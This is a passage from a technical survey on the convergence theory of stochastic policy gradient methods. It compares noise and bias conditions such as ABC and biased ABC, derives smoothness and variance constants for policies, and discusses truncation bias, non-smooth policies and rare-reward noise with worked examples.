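Strong growth, E‖g‖² ≤ α‖∇J‖², covers this estimator but requires the noise to vanish at every stationary point. It is too strict even for REINFORCE on the two-action bandit. There the second moment is p(1−p)² and the squared gradient is p²(1−p)², so their ratio is 1/p, which has no upper limit as the better action becomes rare. Relaxed growth adds a constant:

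E‖g‖² ≤ α‖∇J‖² + β.

The ABC condition also lets the second moment grow with the remaining return gap:

E‖g‖² ≤ 2A(J* − J) + B‖∇J‖² + C.

Khaled and Richtárik (2020), in *Better Theory for SGD in the Nonconvex World*, proposed this condition under the name "expected smoothness". Alacaoglu, Malitsky and Wright (2025), in *Towards Weaker Variance Assumptions for Stochastic Optimization*, trace it to a 1973 paper by Polyak and Tsypkin. On the bandit, REINFORCE satisfies the condition with A = 1/8 and B = C = 0, because p(1−p)² is at most a quarter of the gap 1−p.

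The gap term arises naturally from sampling. A step of size 1/L along the exact gradient raises J by at least ‖∇J‖²/(2L), and it cannot raise J above J*, so

‖∇J‖² ≤ 2L(J* − J).

Now suppose J is the average of the returns J_i on several tasks, and each step uses the exact gradient for one randomly chosen task. If every J_i is L-smooth, applying the inequality to each task and averaging gives

E‖g‖² ≤ 2L(J* − J) + 2L(E J_i* − J*).

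This is the ABC condition with A = L, B = 0 and C equal to the last term, which measures how much the tasks conflict. If one policy is best at every task, C is zero. Khaled and Richtárik derive similar constants for other sampling schemes.

The same inequality shows that B‖∇J‖² could be absorbed into the gap term. Khaled and Richtárik keep it separate because doing so preserves faster rates. With exact gradients, B = 1 and A = C = 0, and their theorem gives the usual ε⁻² steps to reach a gradient norm of ε. If A or C is positive, it gives ε⁻⁴ steps.

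They also fitted both conditions to squared gradient lengths recorded over 500 steps of training a logistic regression. The mean squared error was 0.41 for ABC and 0.57 for relaxed growth. The best ABC fit had B = 0, so both fits used the same number of non-zero constants. This comparison covers only one dataset. Switching to ABC loses little of the theory. Weissmann remarks that all the results in those lecture notes that assume bounded variance extend to ABC.

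### Conditions that permit bias

Absolute error limits bias and noise together by a constant, E‖g − ∇J‖² ≤ Δ². Contractive error limits them by a fraction of the gradient, with δ ≥ 1:

E‖g − ∇J‖² ≤ (1 − 1/δ)‖∇J‖².

The conditions of Ajalloeian and Stich, called the (m, ζ²) bound below, combine relative and absolute limits and treat bias and noise separately.

The first and second moment limits in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* concern the direction and length of the expected estimate:

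⟨∇J, E g⟩ ≥ q‖∇J‖², ‖E g‖ ≤ u‖∇J‖, E‖g − E g‖² ≤ U‖∇J‖² + Q, with 0 < q ≤ u.

These conditions cover an unbiased estimate multiplied by a positive definite matrix, if the matrix's eigenvalues stay within a fixed positive range and the matrix is uncorrelated with the current noise. Such a matrix can change the length of the expected step and turn it away from the gradient, but always by less than 90 degrees.

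Demidovich and colleagues weaken the requirement on direction and combine it with ABC. Their biased ABC condition is

⟨∇J, E g⟩ ≥ b‖∇J‖² − c,

E‖g‖² ≤ 2A(J* − J) + B‖∇J‖² + C.

Here b is a number, not the bias vector. The theorem below needs b to be positive.

The table lists the direct implications, and others follow by combining them. In the counterexamples, v is a fixed non-zero vector, and J = −‖θ‖²/2 unless the Huber objective is specified.

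| Condition | Implies | Does not imply | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded variance, unbiased | Absolute error; relaxed growth | Strong growth | ∇J plus noise of fixed variance |
| Strong growth, unbiased | Relaxed growth | Absolute error | 2∇J or 0, with equal probability |
| Relaxed growth, unbiased | ABC; (m, ζ²) bound; moment limits | Bounded variance | 2∇J or 0, with equal probability |
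| ABC, unbiased | Biased ABC | Relaxed growth | Noise with variance proportional to the return gap, on the Huber objective |
| Absolute error | (m, ζ²) bound | Moment limits | ∇J + v |
| Contractive error | (m, ζ²) bound; moment limits | Absolute error | 0.8∇J |
| (m, ζ²) bound | Biased ABC | Moment limits | ∇J + v |
| Moment limits | Biased ABC | (m, ζ²) bound | 3∇J |
| Biased ABC | None of the others | (m, ζ²) bound; moment limits | 3∇J + v |

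The Huber objective separates ABC from relaxed growth because its gradient never exceeds 1 in length while its return gap grows without limit. Demidovich and colleagues use a different example to show that biased ABC is strictly weaker than the (m, ζ²) bound and the moment limits. Their example fails because its objective is zero everywhere while the estimator's second moment grows without limit, which violates biased ABC too. Their conclusion is still correct, as 3∇J + v shows.

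The ordering in the table matters less for policy gradients. If J is a smooth discounted return with bounded rewards, then biased ABC, absolute error and the (m, ζ²) bound are equivalent apart from their constants. The gap is bounded in this case, so the gradient is too, by the inequality above. Any estimator that meets the biased ABC condition then has a bounded second moment, and so meets the absolute error condition for some Δ, though the guarantee is vacuous if Δ is large enough. Contractive error and the moment limits remain stricter, because they require the expected estimate to shrink to zero along with the gradient.

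### Direction and length

The requirement on the inner product follows from a limit on the length of the bias. The identity behind the ascent inequality makes ⟨∇J, E g⟩ equal to half of ‖∇J‖² + ‖E g‖² minus the squared bias. Dropping ‖E g‖², which is never negative, and inserting the (m, ζ²) bound gives

⟨∇J, E g⟩ ≥ ½(1−m)‖∇J‖² − ½ζ²,

so b = (1−m)/2 and c = ζ²/2. The converse fails because an estimate can point in the right direction and still be far too long. Demidovich and colleagues construct such a case by sampling two parts of an objective, each with probability 1/3, and dividing by the square of that probability instead of by the probability itself. The expected estimate is then 3∇J. The inner product is 3‖∇J‖², so b = 3 and c = 0, but the squared bias is 4‖∇J‖², and the (m, ζ²) bound allows only m below 1. Yet ascent along 3∇J is just exact ascent with a step three times as large.

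For the bandit, an absolute bound on this bias would require ζ² = 0.25. That is four times the largest squared gradient, so the resulting error floor would be meaningless. The inner-product condition gives no error floor.

Rescaling fixes this example and works for every estimator that meets the moment limits. Multiplying g by q/u² leaves a relative bias of at most m = 1 − q²/u² and no additive bias. In practice, these two conditions therefore differ mostly in step size.

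A bias at right angles to the gradient shows a more important advantage. Take J = −‖θ‖²/2 in the plane and let g = ∇J + w, where w has length 1 and is always perpendicular to ∇J. (At θ = 0, w can be any unit vector.) The bias never shrinks, so m = 0 and ζ² = 1, and the earlier bound has a floor of 1. But w does not affect the inner product, so b = 1 and c = 0. After one step

‖θ_{t+1}‖² = (1−η)²‖θ_t‖² + η²,

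and the squared distance from the maximum settles at η/(2−η). With η = 0.01 that is about 0.005, and smaller steps bring it as close to zero as anyone wants. Here the whole error is bias, yet it behaves like noise when the step size shrinks.

A bound on the second moment alone cannot guarantee convergence, because it does not constrain the direction of the gradient estimate. Demidovich and colleagues point out that the reversed gradient g = −∇J satisfies the bound with A = C = 0 and B = 1. On the bandit, this estimator moves the policy towards the worse action from every starting point. The estimator g = 0 also satisfies the bound, with every constant equal to zero, but never changes θ.

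The condition on the inner product excludes both estimators on J = −‖θ‖²/2, but not on the bandit if c is large. On the bandit, the squared gradient is at most 1/16, so the reversed gradient meets the full biased ABC condition with b = 1 and c = 1/8. The convergence theorem is consistent with this because its error floor is then higher than any squared gradient on the bandit. Proving that an estimator satisfies biased ABC is informative only if c/b is small compared with the squared gradients that occur in training.

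### The biased ABC theorem

Let D_t = J* − E J(θ_t) be the expected return gap, with F = D_0. Inserting both parts of the condition into the smoothness inequality gives

D_{t+1} ≤ (1 + LAη²)D_t − η(b − LBη/2) E‖∇J(θ_t)‖² + ηc + (η²L/2)C.

If η ≤ b/(LB), the factor b − LBη/2 is at least b/2, and Demidovich and colleagues' argument leads to

min_{t<T} E‖∇J(θ_t)‖² ≤ 2(1 + LAη²)^T F/(bηT) + ηLC/b + 2c/b.

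The paper gives the last term as c/b, but the proof yields 2c/b. The smaller value is correct only in the limit of very small steps. It can fail, for example, when J = −‖θ‖²/2 in the plane, with b = c = 1, B = 2 and A = C = 0, so that the largest permitted step is 1/2. Suppose that on and inside the circle ‖θ‖² = 2, g is half the true gradient plus a perpendicular vector √1.75 times as long as the gradient, always turned the same way, and that outside the circle g = ∇J. This estimator meets the condition everywhere. With η = 1/2, a run that starts on the circle stays on it, rotating by about 41 degrees at each step. Its squared gradient norm is always 2, which equals 2c/b and is twice the paper's value.

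The factor (1 + LAη²)^T comes from the gap term. A larger gap permits more noise, and more noise can widen the gap, so the effect can compound from step to step. The proof multiplies the inequality for step t by the weight 1/(1 + LAη²)^{t+1}, so that the gaps at intermediate steps cancel when the inequalities are summed. The weights add up to at least T/(1 + LAη²)^T, and dividing by their sum gives the factor in the bound.

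With L = A = F = b = 1 and η = 0.01, the factor is only 1.0001 per step. Over 20,000 steps it grows to 7.4 and the first term of the bound is 0.074. Over 200,000 steps it grows to about 485 million and the first term to about 485,000. The remedy is to choose η no larger than 1/√(LAT). Then LAη² is at most 1/T, and (1 + 1/T)^T is below e ≈ 2.72 for every T. At this step size the first term is at most

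2eF√(LA)/(b√T),

which is 0.038 for 20,000 steps and 0.012 for 200,000. The step size now depends on the length of the run, so someone has to fix T in advance. Steps that shrink under the Robbins–Monro conditions avoid this, because the product of the factors 1 + LAη_t² stays finite when Σ η_t² does.

For a discounted return, we can also remove the exponential factor. If the gap never exceeds G, we can replace C with C + 2AG and then set A to 0. In the example with 200,000 steps of size 0.01, G = 1 and C = c = 0, this lowers the bound from 485,000 to 0.021. The exponential growth therefore comes from a weakness in the bound, and the gap in an actual policy gradient run cannot grow that way.

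The more general biased ABC bound is also looser when A is zero. In the worked example from the previous section, Ajalloeian and Stich's bound was 0.03. Converting their constants gives b = 0.5, c = 0.005, B = 2 and C = 1.02, and the biased ABC bound is then 0.060. Most of the increase comes from replacing b − LBη/2 with its lower bound, b/2. Keeping the exact factor gives a bound of 0.031.

Demidovich and colleagues also prove a theorem about the return itself, under the gradient domination condition ‖∇J‖² ≥ 2μ(J* − J). For small enough steps, the progress that this condition guarantees outweighs the growth from A, and

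D_T ≤ (1 − ημb)^T F + ηLC/(2μb) + c/(μb).

The exponential factor no longer appears, and the initial gap decays geometrically. Additive bias still leaves an error floor, now in the return, which is higher when μ is small.

### Weaker conditions than ABC

Recent work has returned to a condition from the 1950s and 1960s that is weaker than ABC. The Blum–Gladyshev condition ties the noise to the parameters alone:

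E‖g‖² ≤ h²‖θ‖² + k².

Alacaoglu and colleagues show that ABC implies the Blum–Gladyshev condition when J is smooth, because the return gap and the squared gradient then grow at most quadratically in ‖θ‖. They also show that the converse fails. A simple case of their counterexample is J = −(θ₁−θ₂)²/4, with an estimator that samples one of the two coordinates. Every point with θ₁ = θ₂ = s is a maximum, so the gap and the gradient are both zero there, and ABC requires the expected squared length of the estimate to be at most a constant C. The estimate is (−s, s) or (s, −s) with equal probability, so its squared length is 2s², which exceeds any C for large enough s. The Blum–Gladyshev condition still holds.

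For non-concave objectives, the weaker condition makes the problem harder. *Lower Bounds and Proximally Anchored SGD for Non-Convex Minimization Under Unbounded Variance* (Fazla, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) considers unbiased estimators whose variance may grow with the squared distance from the starting point. It proves that any algorithm needs on the order of ε⁻⁶ gradient estimates in the worst case to reach a gradient norm of ε, compared with ε⁻⁴ under bounded variance. Halving ε therefore multiplies the bound by 64 instead of 16.

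Their hard objective has a long gentle slope that θ must cross before reaching the part with the hidden coordinates. The distance is of order F/ε, so the variance may have grown to order F²/ε² by the time θ gets there. This can happen even with bounded returns, because a slope of about ε over that distance raises J by only about F.

Fazla and colleagues match the lower bound with an algorithm that pulls θ back towards an anchor point. For ascent, it takes noisy gradient steps on J(θ) − (λ/2)‖θ − θ_anchor‖², which keeps θ where the noise is moderate. The penalty shifts the maximum, so the algorithm moves the anchor from time to time. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Unbounded Problems* (2026) reports a rate under Blum–Gladyshev for plain stochastic gradient steps with step sizes proportional to 1/√(t+1), but this rate is slower than the best possible order.

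These results assume unbiased estimates. Other work lets the limits on bias and noise change during the run. In *Convergence of Momentum-Based Optimization Algorithms with Time-Varying Parameters* (2025), the bias may grow with the gradient norm, but the coefficient in its bound must go to zero, while the variance may increase with the number of steps. *Convergence rate of stochastic gradient descent under Łojasiewicz type condition* (2026) describes an earlier theorem for objectives with gradient domination, in which the bias shrinks like t^(−δ) and the noise level may grow like a power of t. Gaussian smoothing with a shrinking smoothing parameter τ also has shrinking bias and growing noise when the observed returns are noisy. Fixed constants describe that estimator poorly, because constants large enough for the noise late in the run overstate it at the start, and a fixed bias constant c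 leaves an error floor even though the bias disappears.

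## Where the constants come from: policies, rewards and horizons

The convergence theorems take L, the noise level and the size of the bias as given. For policy gradients, we can't compute these numbers directly from J, because J depends on an environment that the algorithm only samples. Yuan and colleagues derive all three from the reward scale, the discount factor and two properties of the policy, which an engineer can check on paper.

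They assume that no reward exceeds r_max in absolute value and that, for every state s and every θ,

E‖∇log π_θ(a|s)‖² ≤ G² and E‖∇²log π_θ(a|s)‖ ≤ K,

where the expectations are over actions drawn from the policy. G limits the typical length of the score function, and K limits how fast the score changes with θ. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* introduced conditions of this kind. Many other papers, including that of Zhang and colleagues, require the same limits for every single action, which is much stricter.

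### Smoothness, noise and truncation

Write ψ_k for the score of the action at step k and Ψ_t = ψ_0 + … + ψ_t for the running sum. Differentiating the expected reward at step t twice gives

∇²E[r_t] = E[ r_t (Ψ_tΨ_tᵀ + Σ_{k≤t} ∇²log π_θ(a_k|s_k)) ].

Each score has mean zero given the past, so the cross terms in E‖Ψ_t‖² vanish, which leaves at most (t+1)G². The second derivative of E[r_t] is therefore at most r_max(t+1)(G²+K) in norm. Discounting and adding up over t, with Σ γ^t(t+1) = 1/(1−γ)², gives

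L = r_max(G² + K)/(1−γ)².

Older proofs give larger constants because they don't use this cancellation. If every score can have length G and all of them can point the same way, ‖Ψ_t‖² can reach (t+1)²G², and the sum becomes (1+γ)/(1−γ)³, which is the factor in Zhang and colleagues' constant. At γ = 0.99 with r_max = G = K = 1, their L is about 2,000,000, and Yuan and colleagues' is 20,000. With exact gradients and a step size of 1/L, the smaller constant allows steps about a hundred times as long.

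The noise bound uses the same cancellation. The GPOMDP estimate from one trajectory is Σ γ^t r_t Ψ_t. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its squared length is at most r_max²/(1−γ) times Σ γ^t‖Ψ_t‖², so

E‖g‖² ≤ ν = G²r_max²/(1−γ)³.

For REINFORCE, the corresponding bound is HG²r_max²/(1−γ)². It keeps growing as trajectories get longer, while the GPOMDP bound does not.

Cutting trajectories off after H steps replaces J with J_H, the expected return over those steps. The missing part of the gradient is Σ_{t≥H} γ^t E[r_tΨ_t], and another use of Cauchy–Schwarz limits its length:

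‖∇J_H − ∇J‖ ≤ D′γ^H, where D′ = (Gr_max/(1−γ)) · √(1/(1−γ) + H).

Setting H = 0 in this formula bounds the gradient itself, by Gr_max/(1−γ)^{3/2}.

### The stationarity theorem

With one trajectory per update and a constant step η, the theorem of Yuan and colleagues reads

E‖∇J(θ_U)‖² ≤ F/(ηT) + ηLν/2 + 3Dγ^H + D′²γ^{2H},

where θ_U is an iterate chosen uniformly at random, F is again the initial return gap, and D is D′ times the bound on the gradient, Gr_max/(1−γ)^{3/2}. It holds for any positive η, though large steps make the second term useless. Their general version assumes only the ABC condition, smoothness and a limit on the truncation error. The policy assumptions imply ABC with A = 0, B = 1 − 1/N and C = ν/N, where N is the number of trajectories per update.

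To bring the expected squared gradient down to order ε², it is enough to use steps of η = ε²N/(2Lν) and a total of

TN = 8FLν/ε⁴

trajectories, each with a length of order log(1/ε)/(1−γ). The batch size N can be anything from 1 to 2ν/ε². Doubling it doubles the step size and halves the number of updates, so the total stays the same. This gives the ε⁻⁴ sample complexity. Previous analyses of this general setting required batches of order ε⁻¹ or ε⁻², which is not how most people run these algorithms.

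The table gives the constants for r_max = G = K = 1. It uses the largest possible initial gap, 2/(1−γ), which is 200 at γ = 0.99.

| Quantity | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness constant L | 200 | 20,000 |
| GPOMDP second moment ν | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Upper bound on the gradient's length | 32 | 1,000 |
| Steps per trajectory for a truncation bias below 0.01 | about 90 | about 1,280 |
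| Sufficient trajectories for ε = 1 | 3.2 × 10⁷ | 3.2 × 10¹³ |

In this theorem, a truncation bias of 0.01 matters even when the target is 1. At γ = 0.99 and H = 1,280, the term 3Dγ^H is about 29, and it falls below 1 only when trajectories are about 1,630 steps long. The term is this large because D multiplies the bias by the largest gradient the assumptions allow, which is 1,000. The ascent inequality avoids this product. Truncation is an additive bias with m = 0 and ζ = D′γ^H, so Ajalloeian and Stich's bound, with the same step size and number of trajectories, comes to ε² + ζ². For ε = 1 and H = 1,280 that is 1.0001, so trajectories of 1,280 steps are long enough.

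### What 32 trillion trajectories mean in practice

At 1,280 steps per trajectory, the total is about 4 × 10¹⁶ environment steps, which would take about 1,300 years on a simulator that runs a million steps per second. With one trajectory per update, the prescribed step size is 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The bound gives a number of trajectories that is enough for every environment and policy that meet the assumptions, including the worst one, so it does not imply that training on a particular problem requires that many.

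The formula overestimates L even on the two-action bandit. With a single parameter, G² and K are both 1/4, so the formula gives L = 0.5, about five times the true value of 0.096. The overestimate can grow with the horizon, because the derivation allows every reward to depend on every earlier action. If each action affects only its own reward and not later states, the same argument gives L = r_max(G²+K)/(1−γ), which at γ = 0.99 is a hundred times smaller than the general formula gives.

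The bound even depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, subtracting 1/2 from each leaves the task unchanged and the largest possible gap at 100, but it halves r_max. The bound on L also halves, ν falls to a quarter of its value, and the sufficient number of trajectories drops by a factor of eight.

An engineer can replace the worst part of the calculation, the bound on the variance of the gradient estimate, with a measurement, since the variance is easy to estimate from a batch of trajectories. If it stays below 100 throughout training, instead of the million that the theory allows, the same argument requires 3.2 × 10⁹ trajectories. L is harder to replace, because a few measurements of curvature give little information about the curvature at values of θ that training has not yet reached.

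How the bound scales is more useful than its value. The trajectory length needs little adjustment when the target gets stricter, but the bound depends heavily on the discount factor. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the sufficient number of trajectories by a million, partly because the returns and gradients are larger, which makes ε = 1 a stricter target.

There is also evidence that the exponent in ε⁻⁴ is tight. *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (Paczolay, Papini and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching lower bound for algorithms that query one policy at a time. The proof uses an artificial model in which the learner receives rewards and scores but not states or actions, and rewards may depend directly on θ. Whether the bound holds for ordinary decision processes is still open. In the same model, learners that can compare two policies using the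 same randomness need only order ε⁻³ queries.

### Removing the truncation bias

The bound on the truncation bias is small only for trajectories several times longer than 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 and H = 100 it is 518, about half the largest possible gradient. The actual bias can be much smaller, but a short cut-off can reverse the direction of ascent. Suppose the policy makes a single decision at the start. One action gives a reward of 1 immediately, and the other gives a reward of 10 after 200 steps, with a discounted value of 10 × 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.34. If p is the probability of choosing the immediate reward, the true gradient is −0.34·p(1−p), but with a cut-off at 100 steps the expected estimate is p(1−p). Ascent therefore moves towards the worse action from every starting point. The bias shrinks along with the gradient but is almost four times as large, so m would have to be about 15. The convergence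 theorem requires m to be below 1.

Zhang and colleagues remove the truncation bias by choosing the length of each trajectory at random. Their estimator works as follows.

1. Draw a length T with probability (1−γ)γ^T and run the policy for T steps. The state and action reached at that point, (s_T, a_T), then have the discounted distribution that appears in the exact gradient.
2. Draw a second length T′ with probability (1−√γ)γ^{T′/2} and continue from there for T′ more steps, adding up the rewards with weights γ^{t/2}. Call the sum Q̂.
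3. Return g = Q̂ · ∇log π_θ(a_T|s_T)/(1−γ).

The continuation reaches its t-th step with probability γ^{t/2}, and the reward there has weight γ^{t/2}. The product is γ^t, so Q̂ is unbiased even though every run is finite. An earlier method used no weights and stopped sooner. Its estimate is also unbiased, but it has no upper bound. With the weights, Q̂ never exceeds r_max/(1−√γ), so the gradient estimate is bounded if the scores are. Zhang and colleagues need this bound on the gradient estimate for their results on escaping saddle points.

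The random-horizon estimator is noisier than GPOMDP because each run uses the score of only one action and multiplies it by 1/(1−γ). Suppose γ = 0.99, every reward is 1 and scores have a mean squared length of 1. The true gradient is then zero, so everything an estimator returns is noise. The variance of GPOMDP is about 500,000 with long trajectories, while that of the random-horizon estimator is about 133 million, or 265 times as much. The random runs are shorter, averaging about 300 steps instead of 1,280, but this offsets only a small part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues also propose subtracting a separately sampled estimate of the state's value, which halves the variance in this example.

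An unbiased estimator can be more efficient than this. Paczolay and colleagues stop the trajectory with probability 1−γ after every step, add up the rewards without discounting, and keep the scores of all actions. A reward at step t counts only if the trajectory is still running, which has probability γ^t, so the estimate is again unbiased. Their variance bound is 8G²r_max²/(1−γ)³, eight times the bound for GPOMDP with a fixed cut-off. In the example with constant rewards, the variance is about 2 million, four times that of long GPOMDP trajectories. But the average trajectory is only 100 steps long, so for the same number of environment steps this estimator is less noisy than GPOMDP.

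Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with REINFORCE*, instead reduce the bias over time by lengthening the trajectories logarithmically. They also use the scores from only the first part of each trajectory, so that enough rewards follow every action whose score is used. If that part is half the trajectory and γ = 0.99, their condition requires trajectories of about 2,100 steps at the first update and 3,900 at the millionth.

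### Which policies meet the assumptions

The softmax policy with a separate parameter for each state and action easily meets the condition. When the policy picks action a, the score is 1 − π(a|s) in the coordinate of that action and −π(b|s) in that of every other action b. Its expected squared length is 1 − Σ_b π(b|s)², which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Yuan and colleagues therefore get G² = 1 − 1/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions, and K = 1. For rewards between 0 and 1, L is then below 2/(1−γ)², whereas *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) uses 8/(1−γ)³. At γ = 0.99, these two expressions equal 20,000 and 8 million.

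If the task has a fixed number of steps and the policy has separate parameters for each, an algorithm can train one step at a time while holding the later ones fixed. *Beyond Stationarity* (2023) treats each step as a decision process of length one and obtains L = 2hr_max when h steps remain. L grows linearly with the horizon because only one decision changes at a time.

Gaussian policies with a fixed standard deviation also meet the assumptions on average. If the action has mean φ(s)ᵀθ and standard deviation σ, where φ(s) is a vector of state features, then the score is (a − φ(s)ᵀθ)φ(s)/σ². When φ(s) has length at most 1, G² = K = 1/σ². *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) uses a smoothness constant of the same form for these policies. No bound on the score holds for every action, because a Gaussian occasionally produces actions far from its mean. Zhang and colleagues therefore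 require bounded actions, features and parameters, and suggest a truncated Gaussian.

L and ν are both proportional to 1/σ², so the number of trajectories sufficient for the guarantee is proportional to 1/σ⁴. Reducing the width σ from 1 to 0.1 multiplies that number by 10,000. A policy that explores less gives noisier gradient estimates because the estimator attributes the whole difference between two returns to a small difference between the actions.

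### Where smoothness fails

In practice, engineers often let the algorithm learn σ together with the mean. Then 1/σ² has no upper limit, and G and K no longer exist. *Stochastic Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (2018) warns that a learned width can undermine its assumptions on the policy's derivatives and on the estimator's variance. (It can also give importance ratios infinite variance.)

J may also stop being smooth as the policy narrows. Consider a single decision with reward 1 for a positive action and −1 for a negative one. If the policy is Gaussian with mean μ and width σ, the return depends only on μ/σ, and its largest second derivative in μ is about 0.48/σ². This is 48 at σ = 0.1 and 4,800 at σ = 0.01, so no single smoothness constant L works for all widths. Once μ is positive, ascent also tends to shrink σ, because a narrower policy chooses negative actions less often. If the reward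 varied smoothly with the action, J would stay smooth as the policy narrowed, though the gradient estimates could still become noisier. A lower limit on σ restores both policy assumptions.

Neural networks are a more serious case because most modern policies use them. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a multi-layer network may violate their assumptions unless something restricts its parameters. The smallest example has two weights, v and w, and picks the better action of the bandit with probability σ(vw), where σ now stands for the logistic function. The policy is the same everywhere on the curve vw = 1, but the second derivative of J with respect to v is about −0.09w² there, so its magnitude grows without bound as w increases. At w = 100 it is about −900, and a step in v that would be harmless at w = 1 can change the policy completely.

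If the weights stay in a bounded region, a network built from smooth functions has a finite L there, and the ascent inequality needs smoothness only along the segments between successive iterates. But the engineer doesn't know the region in advance. Projecting the weights back onto a fixed set would keep them in a known region, but it changes the update, and Yuan and colleagues leave extending their theorem to projected ascent for future work.

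Many networks use rectified linear units, which compute max(0, x) and have a kink at zero. Since max(0, θ) + max(0, −θ) = |θ|, a small network with two of these units can pick the better action with probability 1/(1+e^{|θ|}). This probability is highest at θ = 0, where it equals 1/2. Just to either side of zero, the gradient has length close to 1/4 and points towards zero. Unless ascent lands exactly on zero, it keeps stepping across it, and the gradient never becomes small. If the steps shrink, the return converges to its maximum, but the gradient still does not converge to zero. The stationarity theorem therefore fails here, even though ascent has found the best policy the network can represent. In larger problems, averaging over many states can smooth out some of the kinks, but this is not guaranteed.

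Policies that give some actions a probability of exactly zero have a similar defect. Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, study a family of alternatives to softmax and prove smoothness, with a constant of order (1−γ)⁻³, for members that keep every probability positive. They exclude Tsallis policies with an exponent above 1, which can give actions zero probability. With two actions and an exponent of 2, for example, the probability of the better action is 1/2 + θ/4, clipped to [0, 1], where θ is the difference between the two parameters. The gradient on the bandit is 1/4 between θ = −2 and θ = 2 and jumps to zero outside that range. Below −2 the policy never tries the better action, so every gradient estimate is zero and ascent cannot leave this region.

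A smooth policy is no help if the rewards are unbounded. In the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory, the state changes linearly and the cost is quadratic. Take a state x that starts at 1, a control u = −kx, the update x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t and the reward −(x² + u²), and ignore exploration noise. The return is

J(k) = −(1+k²)/(1 − γ(1−k)²)

as long as γ(1−k)² is below 1, and minus infinity otherwise. At γ = 0.99 the best gain is k ≈ 0.62, with a return of −1.6. At k = 0 the controller does nothing, the return is −100 and the gradient is 19,800. A step size of 0.0001 moves k to 1.98, where the return is −100 again. A step size of 0.00011 moves it to 2.18, where the cost is infinite.

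With small enough steps, exact policy gradient ascent still converges to the optimum on this problem at a linear rate, meaning that the remaining gap shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2018 proof of this by Maryam Fazel and colleagues. In the example, controllers with k between 0 and 1.98 are no worse than the starting one, and all others are worse. The curvature in that range is at most about 7.9 million, so exact steps of size 1/L, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, never lower the return or leave the range. With noisy estimates, one unusually large step can still carry k across the edge.

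## Noise that is too large: rare rewards, heavy tails and gradient clipping

The convergence theorems need a finite limit on the noise. For some policies and rewards no such limit exists. More often one exists but is of little use, because the gradient is far smaller than the noise. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compare the two using the noise scale

κ = E‖n‖² / ‖∇J + b‖²,

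which is the variance of the estimate from one trajectory divided by the squared length of its expected value. Averaging B independent trajectories reduces the ratio to κ/B, so noise makes up most of a batch gradient until B exceeds κ.

### Rare rewards

On the two-action bandit, REINFORCE has variance p(1−p)³. When the better action has probability p = 0.001, this is just under 0.001, so a bounded-variance condition holds easily. But the gradient is also about 0.001 and its square is about a millionth, so the noise scale, which is the variance divided by the squared gradient, is (1−p)/p = 999. About 77% of batches of 256 samples contain no success, so their gradient estimate is exactly zero. The stationarity theorems don't rule this out, because a squared gradient of a millionth already meets almost any target.

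Language models that train on pass-or-fail problems face the same difficulty. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the gradient is p(1−p) times the difference between the average score of its correct responses and that of its incorrect ones. In a sample of G responses, about Gp are correct and G(1−p) are incorrect, so the variance of this difference is roughly proportional to

1/(Gp) + 1/(G(1−p)) = 1/(Gp(1−p)).

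In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) use this formula to explain why hard problems give noisy gradients. Lowering the success rate from 1/2 to 1/100 multiplies the variance by 25. The factor p(1−p) then shrinks the noise and the signal equally. When they trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on programming problems, they got the best results by putting the most weight on problems with success rates between 0.3 and 0.5. They estimate that a much stronger emphasis on hard problems helps only if those problems carry at least 2.25 times as much signal as the average one.

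### Narrow policies and heavy-tailed ones

How much noise a Gaussian policy adds as its width σ shrinks depends on the baseline. Suppose the reward is 1 at the policy's mean action and rises with slope 1. An action σz away from the mean, with z standard normal, then gives the estimate

(1 + σz) · z/σ = z/σ + z².

Its mean is 1 at every width, but its variance is 1/σ² + 2, or about 10,000 at σ = 0.01. Subtracting a baseline of 1 from the reward leaves z², whose variance is only 2. A good baseline therefore stops the variance from growing this way as σ shrinks, but it can't remove reward noise that is independent of the action. Such noise, with variance s², adds s²/σ² to the variance of the estimate.

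Bedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *On the Hidden Biases of Policy Mirror Ascent in Continuous Action Spaces*, raise a different objection to Gaussian policies. A proof that relies on one bound for all scores has to handle separately the actions whose scores exceed it. If the average length of the score over those actions, weighted by their probability, is at most λ, then the gradient guarantee after K trajectories is of order 1/√K + λ. Bedi and colleagues call the λ term a hidden bias.

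This term comes from the proof and need not be present in the algorithm. Yuan and colleagues' theorem covers fixed-width Gaussian policies without using it. The gradient estimate is actually biased if the software discards extreme actions or computes the score of a truncated action instead of the sampled one, but the bias may be tiny. With σ = 1 and features of length 1, excluding actions more than R standard deviations from the mean gives λ = √(2/π)·e^(−R²/2), which is 0.11 for R = 2 and about three millionths for R = 5.

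As a remedy, Bedi and colleagues propose a Cauchy policy, which chooses actions far from its centre much more often. If x is the distance from the centre in units of the width σ, its score is

(2x/(1+x²)) · φ(s)/σ.

The first factor never exceeds 1 in size, so the score is bounded over all actions. A heavy-tailed policy can thus have a bounded score even though a Gaussian policy's score is unbounded. However, the mean squared score here is ‖φ(s)‖²/(2σ²), only half the Gaussian value, and it still grows without limit as the policy narrows. Extreme actions can also make the updates unstable, so Bedi and colleagues penalise large parameter changes and average gradient estimates over successive updates. For bounded rewards, they prove convergence with about ε⁻⁴ trajectories and a constant batch size.

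They tested the method on a car in a valley with a reward of 10 on the near side and 500 on the far side. Their method, which uses a Cauchy policy, found the larger reward, while a method with a Gaussian policy earned little even though its gradient norm went to zero. That result supports wider exploration, but it's weak evidence for the hidden bias, because that bias would have kept the gradient away from zero. The two methods differed in their update rule as well as their policy.

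### Measuring the quality of gradient estimates

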